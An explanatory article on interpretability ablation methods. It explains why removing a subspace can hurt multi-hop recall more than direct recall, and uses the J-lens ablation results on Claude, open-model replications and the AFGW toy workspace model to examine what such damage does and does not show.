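# Why ablating a subspace can hurt multi-hop recall more than direct recall, and what that shows

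## What are direct and composed queries, and what does ablating a subspace do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how such networks compute their outputs. They often test an idea by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the model's internal state while it runs, and then measure what the model can no longer do. Sometimes the part they remove is a subspace, the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions in the space of internal states. Removing a subspace often hurts the model's answers to questions that chain two facts together more than its answers to questions that need only one. Whether that difference shows where the model keeps a fact or does its reasoning depends on what the researchers removed, which questions they compared and how they measured the drop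 in performance.

### Inside the model

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B), and refines that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. One run through the whole stack is a forward pass, which produces one new token.

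The layers communicate through the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer's work as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP)

Attention brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position separately. Because the layers only add to what is already there, whatever layer 10 writes is still present at layer 30 unless something in between cancels it. For the same reason, a later layer can add back what an experimenter has deleted.

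After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. To get next-token probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If the only candidates were "8", with a logit of 3, and "6", with a logit of 1, "8" would get a probability of about 0.88.

### Queries and hops

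"The number of legs on a spider is" is a direct query because one stored association, from spiders to eight legs, is enough to answer it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the composed, or multi-hop, query "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Answering it takes two associations, or hops, linked by an item the query never names. That item, here the spider, is called the bridge entity.

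Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, put this formally. A single fact is a triple (e, r, e′), in which the relation r takes the entity e to the entity e′, so that r(e) = e′. A query with k hops applies k relations in turn:

e_k = r_{k−1}(… r_1(r_0(e_0)) …)

The entities e_1 to e_{k−1} are the bridge entities. In the spider example, e_0 is web-spinning, r_0 is "animal that does this", e_1 is the spider, r_1 is "number of legs", and e_2 is eight.

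Every composed query has matched hops, which are direct queries, one for each association it needs. For the spider query, these are "The animal that spins webs is the" and "The number of legs on a spider is". In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) built datasets of such queries about invented people. Their composed query "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" has two matched hops: who Russ is married to (Hay), and where Hay was born (a city called Showing).

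Matched hops matter because a model can answer every hop correctly and still fail the composed query, even when no one has altered its activations. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). Liu and colleagues sorted the questions in the MQuAKE benchmark by whether the model also answered the single hops correctly. Llama 3 8B answered both hops correctly for 1,029 two-hop questions but got the composed version wrong for 420 of them (41 percent). For the older GPT-J-6B, the share was 56 percent.

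"Composed" describes how the question is worded, and a model need not answer it in two steps. Many web pages may directly link web-spinning animals with eight legs, so the model could have learned the answer as a single association. Balesni and colleagues used invented people to rule out memorised answers. For real-world facts, Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a model splits a k-hop query into steps or encodes the combined relation as a unit.

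### Removing a subspace

Suppose a researcher has chosen k directions. Stack them as the columns of a matrix U, after first making them orthonormal, which means that each has length one and all are at right angles to one another. Then UUᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies inside the subspace, and the simplest ablation subtracts it:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

In a three-dimensional example, the activation is h = (2, 1, 3) and the subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The coordinate of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of h inside the subspace is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose coordinate along u is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. This changes two of the three entries and flips the sign of one. An ablated direction is generally spread over many entries of the vector, and ablation also removes anything else the model had written along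 u, whether or not it relates to the query.

The right angles matter because, if two directions overlap, subtracting the projection onto each one separately removes the shared part twice.

Setting a coordinate to zero sounds like deleting information, but zero may be a strange value for that coordinate to take. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the point about whole components: nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral state for them. The mean-preserving version of the projection puts the coordinate at its average instead:

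h′ = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation over a reference set of text, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) use this form in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, with μ taken from a neutral corpus that shares no material with their test questions. In the toy example, let μ be (1, 3, 1). Its coordinate along u is 3, so the ablated vector becomes (2.6, 1.8, 3), whose coordinate along u is also 3. Zeroing moved the activation a distance of 2, while mean ablation moves it 1. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer), zero ablation removes both the average output and the input-specific part, while mean ablation removes only the input-specific part.

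Resampling replaces the part of the activation in the subspace with the same part from another input. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) writes this as Wh_s + (I − W)h_{s′}, where W = UUᵀ, s is the input that supplies the subspace part and s′ is the input under study. If s has a coordinate of 4 along u, the toy activation becomes (3.2, 2.6, 3).

| Ablation | Coordinate along u | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
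| None | 2 | (2, 1, 3) |
| Zero | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) |
| Mean-preserving | 3 | (2.6, 1.8, 3) |
| Resampled | 4 | (3.2, 2.6, 3) |

All of these keep the part of h orthogonal to the subspace and differ only in what they write inside it. Another method, optimal ablation, writes the constant that harms the model's predictions least. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses it to look for the components involved in recalling facts.

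### Choosing the directions and the place

How we should interpret a subspace depends on the procedure used to choose it. One common procedure trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activation, and takes the direction the classifier relies on. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses this procedure to test behaviour. It fits a probe, projects out the probe's direction, and repeats until no linear classifier can recover the property, then measures how the model's performance has changed. *H-Probes* (2026) ablates a six-dimensional subspace built from a probe for distance in a hierarchy and a probe for depth. However, a probe may find information in the activation that the model never uses.

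A learned intervention optimises U directly for its effect on the model, without a classifier. Kean and Boix-Adsera adjusted U until the model gave nearly the same answers to logic problems when everything outside the subspace was held at its mean. For Qwen3-8B, two dimensions out of 4,096 at layer 22 were enough to preserve performance. The researchers then ablated the same subspace. Directions found this way affect behaviour, at least on the kind of prompt used to find them.

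The third source is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for translating activations into vocabulary words. It measures how a small change in an activation shifts the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives one direction per vocabulary token at each layer. The "spider" direction, for example, is the one that, on average, most disposes the model to output "spider" at some point. *Verbalizable Representations* calls the set of sparse non-negative combinations of these directions the J-space.

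These procedures also differ in whether the subspace is fixed. Kean and Boix-Adsera remove the same one or two dimensions from every prompt. In its broad ablations, *Verbalizable Representations* selects the ten most active lens directions separately at each token position, with exceptions for words the model was about to output. The same procedure can therefore remove quite different directions from a direct query and a composed one.

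Ablations also differ in which layers and token positions they cover. Kean and Boix-Adsera ablate at one layer and every token position, then let the remaining layers run as usual, so those layers can rebuild the missing content from what remains outside the subspace. *Verbalizable Representations* ablates at every position across a band of layers, which makes rebuilding harder and disturbs the model more. If only one position were ablated, attention could still retrieve a copy of the content from an earlier token.

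Removing any subspace does some damage, so careful experiments include a control that removes random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) draws five random subspaces for each joint intervention. In *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026), ablating one fitted subspace made the recall of facts collapse, while ablating the matched random subspace left recall at its normal level. A control like this shows that the choice of directions mattered, but it doesn't explain why ablation would hurt one type of query more than another.

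### The ablation gap

To compare the two types, a researcher measures each with and without the ablation. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Intact model | Ablated model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Composed queries | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The ablation gap is the drop on composed queries minus the drop on direct queries:

gap = (80 − 50) − (95 − 90) = 25 points

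It is a difference of two differences, and it is always specific to the metric used. Doing the same subtraction with probabilities, or with the margin (the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit among incorrect answers), might give a quite different result.

The choice of direct queries matters as much. Suppose the top row contains only questions about leg counts, and the ablation has removed the link between web-spinning and spiders. The model still recalls leg counts but fails the composed queries, so the table shows a clear gap, even though the ablation only broke one ordinary association that no direct query tested. Using the matched hops as the top row would reveal the broken association.

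Some gaps of this sort are very large. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) trained a small language model whose internal modules can exchange information only through a shared channel. One module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both. Zeroing everything the modules received from the channel lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 points on such composed questions and by at most 2.3 points on questions that a single module could answer. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), deleting a quarter of a model's memory experts, the components that hold its facts, left recall of single facts nearly intact but substantially reduced two-hop accuracy.

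Neither experiment removed a subspace as the projection formula does, but in both the researchers had the advantage of knowing roughly what they were breaking. He and Wu cut a line of communication and left the facts in the modules' memories intact, while the other experiment deleted part of the store. The gap had the same sign in both experiments.

With a subspace found inside a large pretrained model, nobody has that knowledge in advance, so the gap itself is used as evidence. The argument is that composed queries fell further, so the subspace contains the fact or the reasoning. Kean and Boix-Adsera argue similarly when they conclude from selective damage that there is a "functionally localizable core machinery for logic", although they compare logic problems with other tasks rather than composed queries with their hops. If the subspace contains the fact, it is odd that ablation barely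 affected the direct query, which needs the same fact. If it contains the reasoning, the direct query's survival is supposed to show that the fact is stored elsewhere. The same gap is therefore used to argue both that the fact is inside the subspace and that it is outside.

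## What has been measured when a subspace is ablated in a large model?

The main evidence for a large production model comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic deleted J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested what it could still do. Two-hop accuracy collapsed, but the model kept many of its other abilities.

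### Computing the J-lens

The lens takes its name from the Jacobian matrix, a table of how far each coordinate of the final residual vector, at position t and at later positions t′, shifts per unit of change in each coordinate of the activation h_ℓ at position t. On a single prompt this table mixes what an activation generally does with what it happens to do there, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over their thousand prompts, which are 128-token sequences of text resembling the model's training data:

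J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U turns shifts in the final vector into shifts in logits. The row of W_U J_ℓ that belongs to a token is that token's J-lens direction at layer ℓ. (Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, a simpler technique that reads a middle layer as if it were the last.)

In a two-dimensional toy model, let J_ℓ have rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), and let the unembedding row for "spider" be (1, 2). The "spider" direction is then (1, 2.5). An activation of (2, 1) scores 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 on it. Projecting that direction out leaves about (1.38, −0.55), which scores zero.

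A real model has more vocabulary tokens than residual-stream dimensions, and the J-lens directions typically span the whole stream, so removing all of them would remove the entire activation. The J-space therefore includes only sparse combinations, usually of no more than 25 directions. About 25 directions are active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they explain at most a tenth of the activation's variance, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

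### The protocol

The ablation starts with an undisturbed run that records the ten most likely next tokens at each position. A second run then zeroes the activation's projection onto each of the ten strongest J-lens directions, at every position and at every layer in the chosen band, except for directions whose tokens were in the first run's top ten. Gurnee and colleagues added this exemption so that the ablation would affect reasoning rather than the ability to say a particular word. On the spider query, it would keep the "8" direction but allow the "spider" direction to be removed, provided that "spider" was not also among the ten most likely next tokens.

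This zero ablation reaches fewer than half of the directions active at a typical position, though it takes the strongest ones.

The light, medium and heavy ablations differ only in the range of layers they cover. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 regardless of the model's actual depth, and they find coherent J-space content from about layer 38 to about layer 92. In a separate experiment on how Claude describes its experiences, they ablated only layers 38–54 because removing more directions or ablating later layers tended to make the responses incoherent. On the smaller Haiku 4.5, responses became less coherent before the descriptions changed in any other way.

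### Two-hop queries and ordinary text

The two-hop test used 50 factual prompts like the spider query. Without ablation, Sonnet 4.5 scored near the maximum. Ablation reduced its accuracy significantly, and the heavy version reduced it to near zero. The paper plots these scores but doesn't give exact figures in the text. The drop to near zero is too large to be sampling error, even with only 50 prompts.

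The prompts favour the method because all 50 have a single-token bridge entity, and the J-lens has directions only for single-token concepts. On another set of 126 multi-hop prompts, with bridge entities of one to four tokens, the lens was much worse at surfacing the longer ones. An ablation built on the same directions would presumably leave more of a longer bridge entity intact, so the near-zero score may not hold for questions that depend on one.

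Gurnee and colleagues also ran the ablation on ordinary text resembling the model's training data, and counted how often the ablated model's most likely next token matched the intact model's. At most positions, the ablation affected the prediction much less than it did on two-hop prompts. Where the prediction did change, the intact model had usually inferred something the passage didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a quoted speech. The ablated model still produced fluent continuations, but they were more generic.

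As a control, the team removed random directions over the medium band of layers. This control is limited because it has no counterpart for the heavy ablation, which produced the near-zero score, and because the paper doesn't mention rescaling the random ablation to move the activation as far as the J-lens ablation does.

The effect of an ablation can depend on how far it moves the activation. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions (the width of Qwen3-8B; Claude's is not public), ten random directions hold on average 10/4,096 of the activation's squared length, or about 0.24 percent. Removing them moves the activation by √0.0024, about 5 percent of its length. If the ten strongest J-lens directions hold 5 percent of the squared length, removing them moves it by √0.05, about 22 percent, which is more than four times as far. A model that performs well after the smaller change might perform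 worse after the larger one, regardless of which directions were removed.

The paper used the stricter control for the experience reports but not for the two-hop result. For the reports, it compared the ablation with perturbations of equal size at the same layers and positions, including some that dampened directions taken from the model's activations on unrelated text. These perturbations left experiential language near its usual level, while the J-space ablation reduced it sharply. That is good evidence that the J-space directions matter for the experience reports.

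### The fourteen tasks

The broader test covered fourteen tasks, with scores compared to those of intact Sonnet 4.5 and, as a smaller-model reference, intact Haiku 4.5. In the table, "held" means the score stayed at or near intact Sonnet's even under heavy ablation, and "fell" means it dropped well below intact Haiku's.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | One of the options offered | Held |
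| Odd one out | One of the items offered | Held |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | A phrase copied from a passage | Held |
| Sentiment | A label | Held |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | A yes-or-no judgement | Held |
| TriviaQA | A short answer from memory | Fell |
| Multi-hop reasoning | A short answer from memory | Fell |
| Analogy completion | The missing term | Fell |
| Caesar cipher | The decoded text | Fell |
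| Translation | A translation | Fell |
| Summarization | A summary | Fell |
| Sonnet writing | A sonnet | Fell |
| GSM8K (school maths), answered directly | A number, with no working | Much less robust than with working |
| GSM8K with chain of thought | Written working, then a number | Much more robust than without |

Ablating the J-space lowered scores on multi-hop reasoning and also on TriviaQA, which consists mostly of questions that ask for one stored fact. TriviaQA scores should have held up if the J-space mattered for composing facts and not for recalling them. However, scores did hold up on MMLU, which also draws heavily on stored knowledge. Gurnee and colleagues mention recall in their descriptions of both groups of tasks. They describe the tasks that held up as solvable by "shallow classifications, comparisons, or factual recall", and those that fell as requiring "recall or free-form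 generation grounded in inferred content".

The two groups differ in the form of the answer. In all five tasks that held, the right answer either appears in the prompt or belongs to a short list of labels. In all seven that fell below Haiku, the model has to produce the answer itself. Picking from a list is easier for a damaged model because the right answer only has to score higher than the other options. Suppose ablation lowers the correct answer's logit from 9 to 5, while a vaguer word has a logit of 6 and the three wrong options have logits of 3, 2 and 1. The model gives the vaguer word when asked an open question, but still picks the correct answer from the four options. (This is a simplification, since a model usually answers multiple-choice questions with a letter.) The same damage to the same fact can therefore cause a large drop on TriviaQA and no drop on MMLU.

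Format probably doesn't explain everything, though. GSM8K with chain of thought requires far more free writing than GSM8K answered directly, yet it held up much better under ablation. The ablated model also still produced fluent text, so having to generate words is not what hurt performance on the other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the intermediate steps means the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space, which fits the maths result well. This explains the TriviaQA result less well, because most TriviaQA questions have no obvious intermediate step to write down. Some do describe their subject indirectly, so they may be composed queries, and a breakdown of the TriviaQA errors by number of hops would show how much of the drop came from those.

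The two versions of GSM8K are also the only pair among the fourteen tasks that keeps the questions fixed and changes the form of the answer. A similar test for facts would give the model TriviaQA questions with four options and MMLU questions without options. If TriviaQA scores recovered and MMLU scores collapsed, answer format would explain the split between them.

### "Recalling simple facts"

Anthropic's public summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists "recalling simple facts," fluent speech and correct grammar among the things the J-space is not involved in. It says that under ablation Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and pull facts out of passages. None of these tasks requires the model to produce a fact from memory unaided, and the summary leaves out TriviaQA, which does.

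Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with that line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country's J-lens direction for another's, answers to direct queries such as "the capital of France is" changed to fit the new country in 42 of 48 trials. For country facts, at least, the model used the J-space even for simple recall. The same swap never worked for facts about small numbers, so the dependence varies a lot with the subject. The summary's claim would be more defensible if it said that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise or locate a fact without the ablated directions but has much more trouble producing one.

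The paper also tentatively suggests using independence from the J-space as an operational definition of "automatic" in a language model. This is reasonable as terminology, but it makes the finding that automatic tasks survive ablation uninformative. Under that definition, TriviaQA is classed as not automatic, and no result on any task could have contradicted the prediction.

### Matched hops

The paper's ablation experiments and appendices include no test of the individual hops in the 50 two-hop prompts. MMLU and TriviaQA can't replace such a test because they ask about other facts. Near-zero accuracy on the two-hop prompts could therefore mean either that the model lost the ability to link two associations or that it just lost one of them.

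The closest measurement is an appendix experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country the prompt was not describing. Naming France is much like the first hop of a composed query about France. They kept 63 items on which the intact model did well on both questions, and ablated only the implied concept's direction.

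Ablation at layers 38–54 barely affected the model's ability to name a country when asked, but the model said a country it had been told not to mention about five times as often. An equally large perturbation aimed at another concept in the same category raised this failure rate only slightly. Ablation at layers 75–92 made the model less likely to say the concept, whether it was told to name it or avoid it.

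This comparison is cleaner than any in the fourteen tasks because both questions require inferring France from the same clues, and the control matches the ablation in size. It shows that a model can name a concept without the concept's early J-lens direction and still need that direction to do something further with the concept. The choice of layers matters, since ablating later layers also hurts performance on the simple question, whereas ablating early ones does not. But avoiding a word differs from looking up a second fact, so the experiment doesn't show how ablation would affect the second step of a composed query, such as recalling how many legs a spider has.

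### What Gurnee and colleagues claim

The paper claims that the J-space carries the intermediate content of the model's silent reasoning. It reports that the ablated model can still parse, classify and extract, but "loses its ability to assemble abstract characterizations of context" and to generate content that depends on them. Stronger support for the claim comes from the paper's other experiments, in which swapping one bridge entity for another changes the answer to match.

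The paper describes the J-space as a small part of the activation that many parts of the network read from and write to, with most of the model's computation happening outside it. It also says that what causes a representation to enter the J-space has not been worked out. It does not claim that facts are stored there, so concluding from the two-hop collapse that Claude keeps its knowledge of spiders in the J-space would go beyond the paper.

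Outside readers have mostly accepted the weaker claim. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains several assessments that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, summarise the results on the fourteen tasks as a selective impairment of flexible reasoning that leaves most basic capacities intact. That is a fair description of the results for multi-hop reasoning and analogies, but it fits TriviaQA only if answering a trivia question counts as flexible reasoning.

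### Open models

There is less evidence from models that anyone can download, and the results are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports ablations on Qwen, an ordinary transformer, and on Ouro and Huginn, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. One test removed the direction for the prompt's argument, which is the concept the prompt asks about, such as France in "the capital of France is". Qwen kept its original answer 72 percent of the time, Ouro 71 percent and Huginn 61 percent. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed any model's answer.

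That control has the same weakness as the random one above. Projecting out a direction removes only the activation's component along it, and a concept unrelated to the prompt will barely be present. Still, a loss of 28 to 39 percent of answers from removing a single direction is substantial. Removing the answer's own direction did far more damage in two of the models, with Ouro keeping 19 percent of its answers and Huginn none. Qwen kept 53 percent. Results like these show why Gurnee and colleagues exempted likely output tokens.

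The same study also removed a span of ten directions. In the looped models, a later pass through the layers could rebuild a single deleted direction but not the wider J-space content. Narrow ablations therefore understate how much the model relies on the directions they remove.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation run on a single Mac, tested the selectivity result in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Gemma-2 models with up to 9 billion. It reproduced several other J-lens findings but not this one. When it removed the most active directions at each position, as Gurnee and colleagues did, reasoning didn't collapse, and in some cases it improved because the ablation stopped the model from answering with fill-in-the-blank underscores. Ablating random subspaces of equal size did as much damage or more.

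On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, *JLence* used a fixed subspace of 40 directions across layers 15–32, with a matched random subspace as the control:

| | Drop in multi-step reasoning | Drop in automatic abilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-space directions | 35.6% | 17.4% | 18.2 |
| Random directions | 31.8% | 42.9% | −11.1 |

*JLence* treats this as a failed replication because removing the J-space hurt reasoning hardly more than removing random directions did. Yet the last column, which is the first minus the second, shows that removing the J-space hurt reasoning more than the automatic tasks, as Gurnee and colleagues would predict, while removing the random subspace did the opposite. This contrast with the control comes almost entirely from how much removing the random subspace hurt the automatic tasks. That much damage is strange, because forty random directions out of Gemma's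 3,584 should hold only about 1 percent of the activation's squared length at any one layer. Either small losses across eighteen layers add up to serious damage, or the scores are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

*JLence* attributes the failure to model size and to differences in how the two projects identify the active directions. Size is a plausible cause, since Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 lost coherence under ablation sooner than its larger models did. Repeating the ablation on a larger open model would be a natural way to check. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced several of the paper's findings on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, but the list in his invited commentary does not include the broad ablation. He also warns that J-lens directions only approximate the ones a model uses, so ablating them removes only a fraction of a concept. If so, a model that can still do a task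 after ablation may be using the part of the concept that remains.

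## Does the damage show where a fact is stored?

Removing a subspace can make a model fail a question even when the fact it needs was stored elsewhere. He and Wu showed this with a model they built, in which they knew where every fact was. Researchers mean several things by "stored", so we separate those meanings before describing the model.

| What "stored" can refer to | In the spider example | What kind of experiment bears on it |
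|---|---|---|
| The weights that encode the association | The weights that turn "spider" into "eight legs" | Changing or transplanting weights |
| The place of retrieval | The layer and token position where those weights write "eight" | Following the intermediate states from layer to layer |
| The directions that carry the retrieved item | The part of the residual stream that holds "eight" afterwards | Ablating or swapping activations |
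| The route to the output | The attention heads and later layers that bring "eight" to the final position | Ablating or swapping activations along particular paths |

Ablating activations does not change the model's weights. When the researcher stops intervening, the model answers normally again, so whatever encodes the association has survived.

The damage doesn't show where the retrieval happened either. Suppose an MLP at layer 10 writes "eight" at the word "spider", and attention copies it to the final position at layer 20. Removing the directions that carry "eight" from the final position at layer 25 makes the model fail, but it would fail in the same way if the retrieval had happened at layer 24. Repeating the ablation at every layer helps a little, because it shows the layer at which those directions begin to matter. But the model may have retrieved the item earlier and held it in other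 directions until then.

Ablating activations can at most provide evidence about the directions that carry the information and the route it takes through the model. Even then, it shows that the model depended on something there without identifying what it was.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, make a similar point about whole components. A module can look critical because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even if its own weights don't encode the capability. To look for the weights that do, they take a base model and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measure how much of an internal instruction-following signal comes back. The likely sources were in shallow layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on. This method needs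 two models that differ in the capability being studied, which is easier to arrange for instruction following than for a single fact, such as the number of legs on a spider.

### A model whose facts sit elsewhere

He and Wu's model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), has 6.9 million parameters. It gets its facts from the prompt, in two kinds of short record. One kind gives the person, out of four, who holds each of four objects ("The holder of football is Jeff."), and the other gives each person's location, also out of four. A local question such as "Where is Jeff?" requires only one kind of record, while "Where is the football?" requires both.

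Two of the model's four modules each read one kind of record, and the other two have no memory. For each token of the answer, the modules go through four rounds of reading and writing. In each round they write messages that compete for a shared workspace, and every module receives the resulting mixture before the next read. The workspace starts empty at every token, so it keeps no records and holds at most what a module has just read.

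With the workspace on, the four main models answered 98 percent of composed questions and 99 percent of local ones. Switching it off produced the large gap that He and Wu report, with losses of 69 to 78 points on composed questions and at most 2.3 on local ones. All the facts were still undamaged in the two memories, so these scores alone do not show that the facts were stored in the workspace.

The size of the drop is also misleading, because it is larger than the missing information explains. When the workspace is off, the module that answers the football question, which He and Wu call the receiver, still has all four people's locations but not the identity of the person holding the football. The best guesses from that information would get 46 to 53 percent of the composed questions right, because some people hold the football more often than others in the data. The models got 21 to 27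 percent, about what picking one of the four locations at random would give.

In one of the four models, ablation cut the number of correct answers from 505 out of 512 to 124. The ideal guesser would have averaged 271, so the receiver's missing information accounts for about 234 of the 381 lost answers. The model could have got the other 147 or so by guessing well from the information it still had, but it had learned to rely on the message and had no good fallback without it. An ablation score therefore mixes the value of the missing information with the model's failure to use the remaining information well.

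In another version, He and Wu let the receiver read both kinds of record on composed questions, so its own memory held everything it needed to answer without a message. Switching off the workspace still lowered the score by 75 points. These models had learned to rely on the other module to identify the person.

### Relay and recombination

We also can't determine from the ablation whether the reasoning, rather than the facts, is in the workspace, because two quite different computations would produce the same damage.

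In the first, the module that stores who holds the football sends the name "Jeff", and the receiver looks up where Jeff is. He and Wu call this recombination, since the receiver combines the message with a fact of its own. In the second, which they call relay, the sending module has already computed the final answer, "room", and the receiver only passes it on. Relay is possible only if the sending module also has access to the locations. In both cases the model answers correctly with the channel open and fails with it cut.

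The usual next step is to swap in a message from another input, but the usual choice of input can't show whether the message is relayed or recombined. Suppose Jeff holds the football in the original prompt, Bill holds it in the other prompt, and Bill is in the hospital in both. The answer is "hospital" whether the message is relayed and contains "hospital", or is recombined and contains "Bill", whose location the receiver then retrieves.

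He and Wu fixed this by choosing prompts in which the candidate computations lead to three different answers. In the original prompt, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. The donor prompt, which supplies the message, gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen. They ran the original prompt with the donor's message in place of its own:

| What the receiver does with the message | Predicted answer | Share of answers in AFGW |
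|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room | 0.7% |
| Relays it | Kitchen | 1.0% |
| Recombines it with its own memory | Hospital | 97.2% |

"Hospital" is a hybrid answer, since it depends on one fact from each prompt. Without the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in only 0.4 percent of cases.

To check that the test could detect relay, He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. In both, the sending module could read all the records. For one model, they scrambled the receiver's location records on every composed training question, so that only relay would work. Each model then answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly. Turning the workspace off cut the scores to 45 and 121, and the ordinary swap changed both models' answers to the donor's every time. Only the three-answer transplant distinguished the models. The relay-trained model gave the donor's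 answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

Scrambling a quarter of those training examples made four other models relay most or all of the time. Whether a network relays or recombines can therefore depend on fairly small differences in its training data, so it is risky to infer the computation from the architecture.

He and Wu also traced how the message acts on the receiver, which finds a record by comparing it with a query vector. When they left Bill's message in place but restored the receiver's original queries for its last lookup, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they left the original message in place and installed only the altered queries, the model gave the same answer as under the full transplant, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. The message works by changing the query that selects a record from the receiver's memory. In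 a variant with three receivers, which held records of people's locations, colours and access rights, one message containing none of those facts led all three to their own hybrid answers in 84 percent of cases.

This affects both conclusions that people draw from an ablation gap. In the main AFGW models, the removed channel contains neither the fact about Bill's location nor the lookup that uses it. In the relay-trained model, the sending module has done the reasoning before anything enters the channel. An ablation gap can occur with either arrangement.

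AFGW differs from a large pretrained model in two obvious ways. It reads its facts from the prompt, whereas Claude, for example, stores the fact that spiders have eight legs in its weights. AFGW's modules also have no other way to communicate, while a residual stream offers many. He and Wu moved one step closer to the ordinary case by testing Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named the owner of an object, then had to find that person's locker code in a table. Transplanting the representation of another name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This effect is much weaker than in AFGW, but it is still hard to explain unless the model was using the transplanted name to search the table.

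### Information that is readable and information that is needed

AFGW's designers decided what each module could read. In a pretrained model, researchers have to find the relevant directions, and two common methods can identify entirely different ones.

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, asked models questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe could recover the dates almost perfectly from the activations (R² = 0.98). Ablating the probe's directions reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, no more than ablating random directions did. The team then used distributed alignment search, which trains a subspace for its effect on the model's output. Ablating a four-dimensional subspace found this way at the same layer reduced accuracy from 42 percent to zero.

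The angle between the probe's subspace and the one the model needed was about 88 degrees, about what two random subspaces would give. For two random k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, the typical angle is about arccos √(k/d). With k = 2 and d = 2,304, this gives arccos 0.029, or 88.3 degrees.

The damage also didn't show where the model worked out the answer. Fadnavis and colleagues ablated the subspace at layer 1, which ruined the model's conversion of calendar dates into durations, but their analysis of the later layers suggests that this conversion happens at layers 20–25.

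*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) reports a milder version of the same split. The researchers broke down a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, some of which the model also used to produce its answers. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27 percent of outputs, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe used and 1 percent for random ones. The probe therefore relied on some features that were relevant to the model's answers and many that weren't.

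A serious objection to concluding that the model ignores what a probe can read is that the information may survive the ablation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that after a probe's direction is ablated, a new probe trained on the ablated activations can still find the information, so the model may be able to find it too. When the study erased the whole subspace from which linear probes could read the information, performance did suffer. The small drop in the date experiment could therefore mean that the dates were still available in other directions. Fadnavis and colleagues reply in part that the subspaces that standard erasure methods remove are also nearly at right angles to the DAS subspace. But that angle doesn't measure how much erasing those subspaces would reduce accuracy. A more convincing test would be to erase every linearly readable trace of the dates and ask the questions again.

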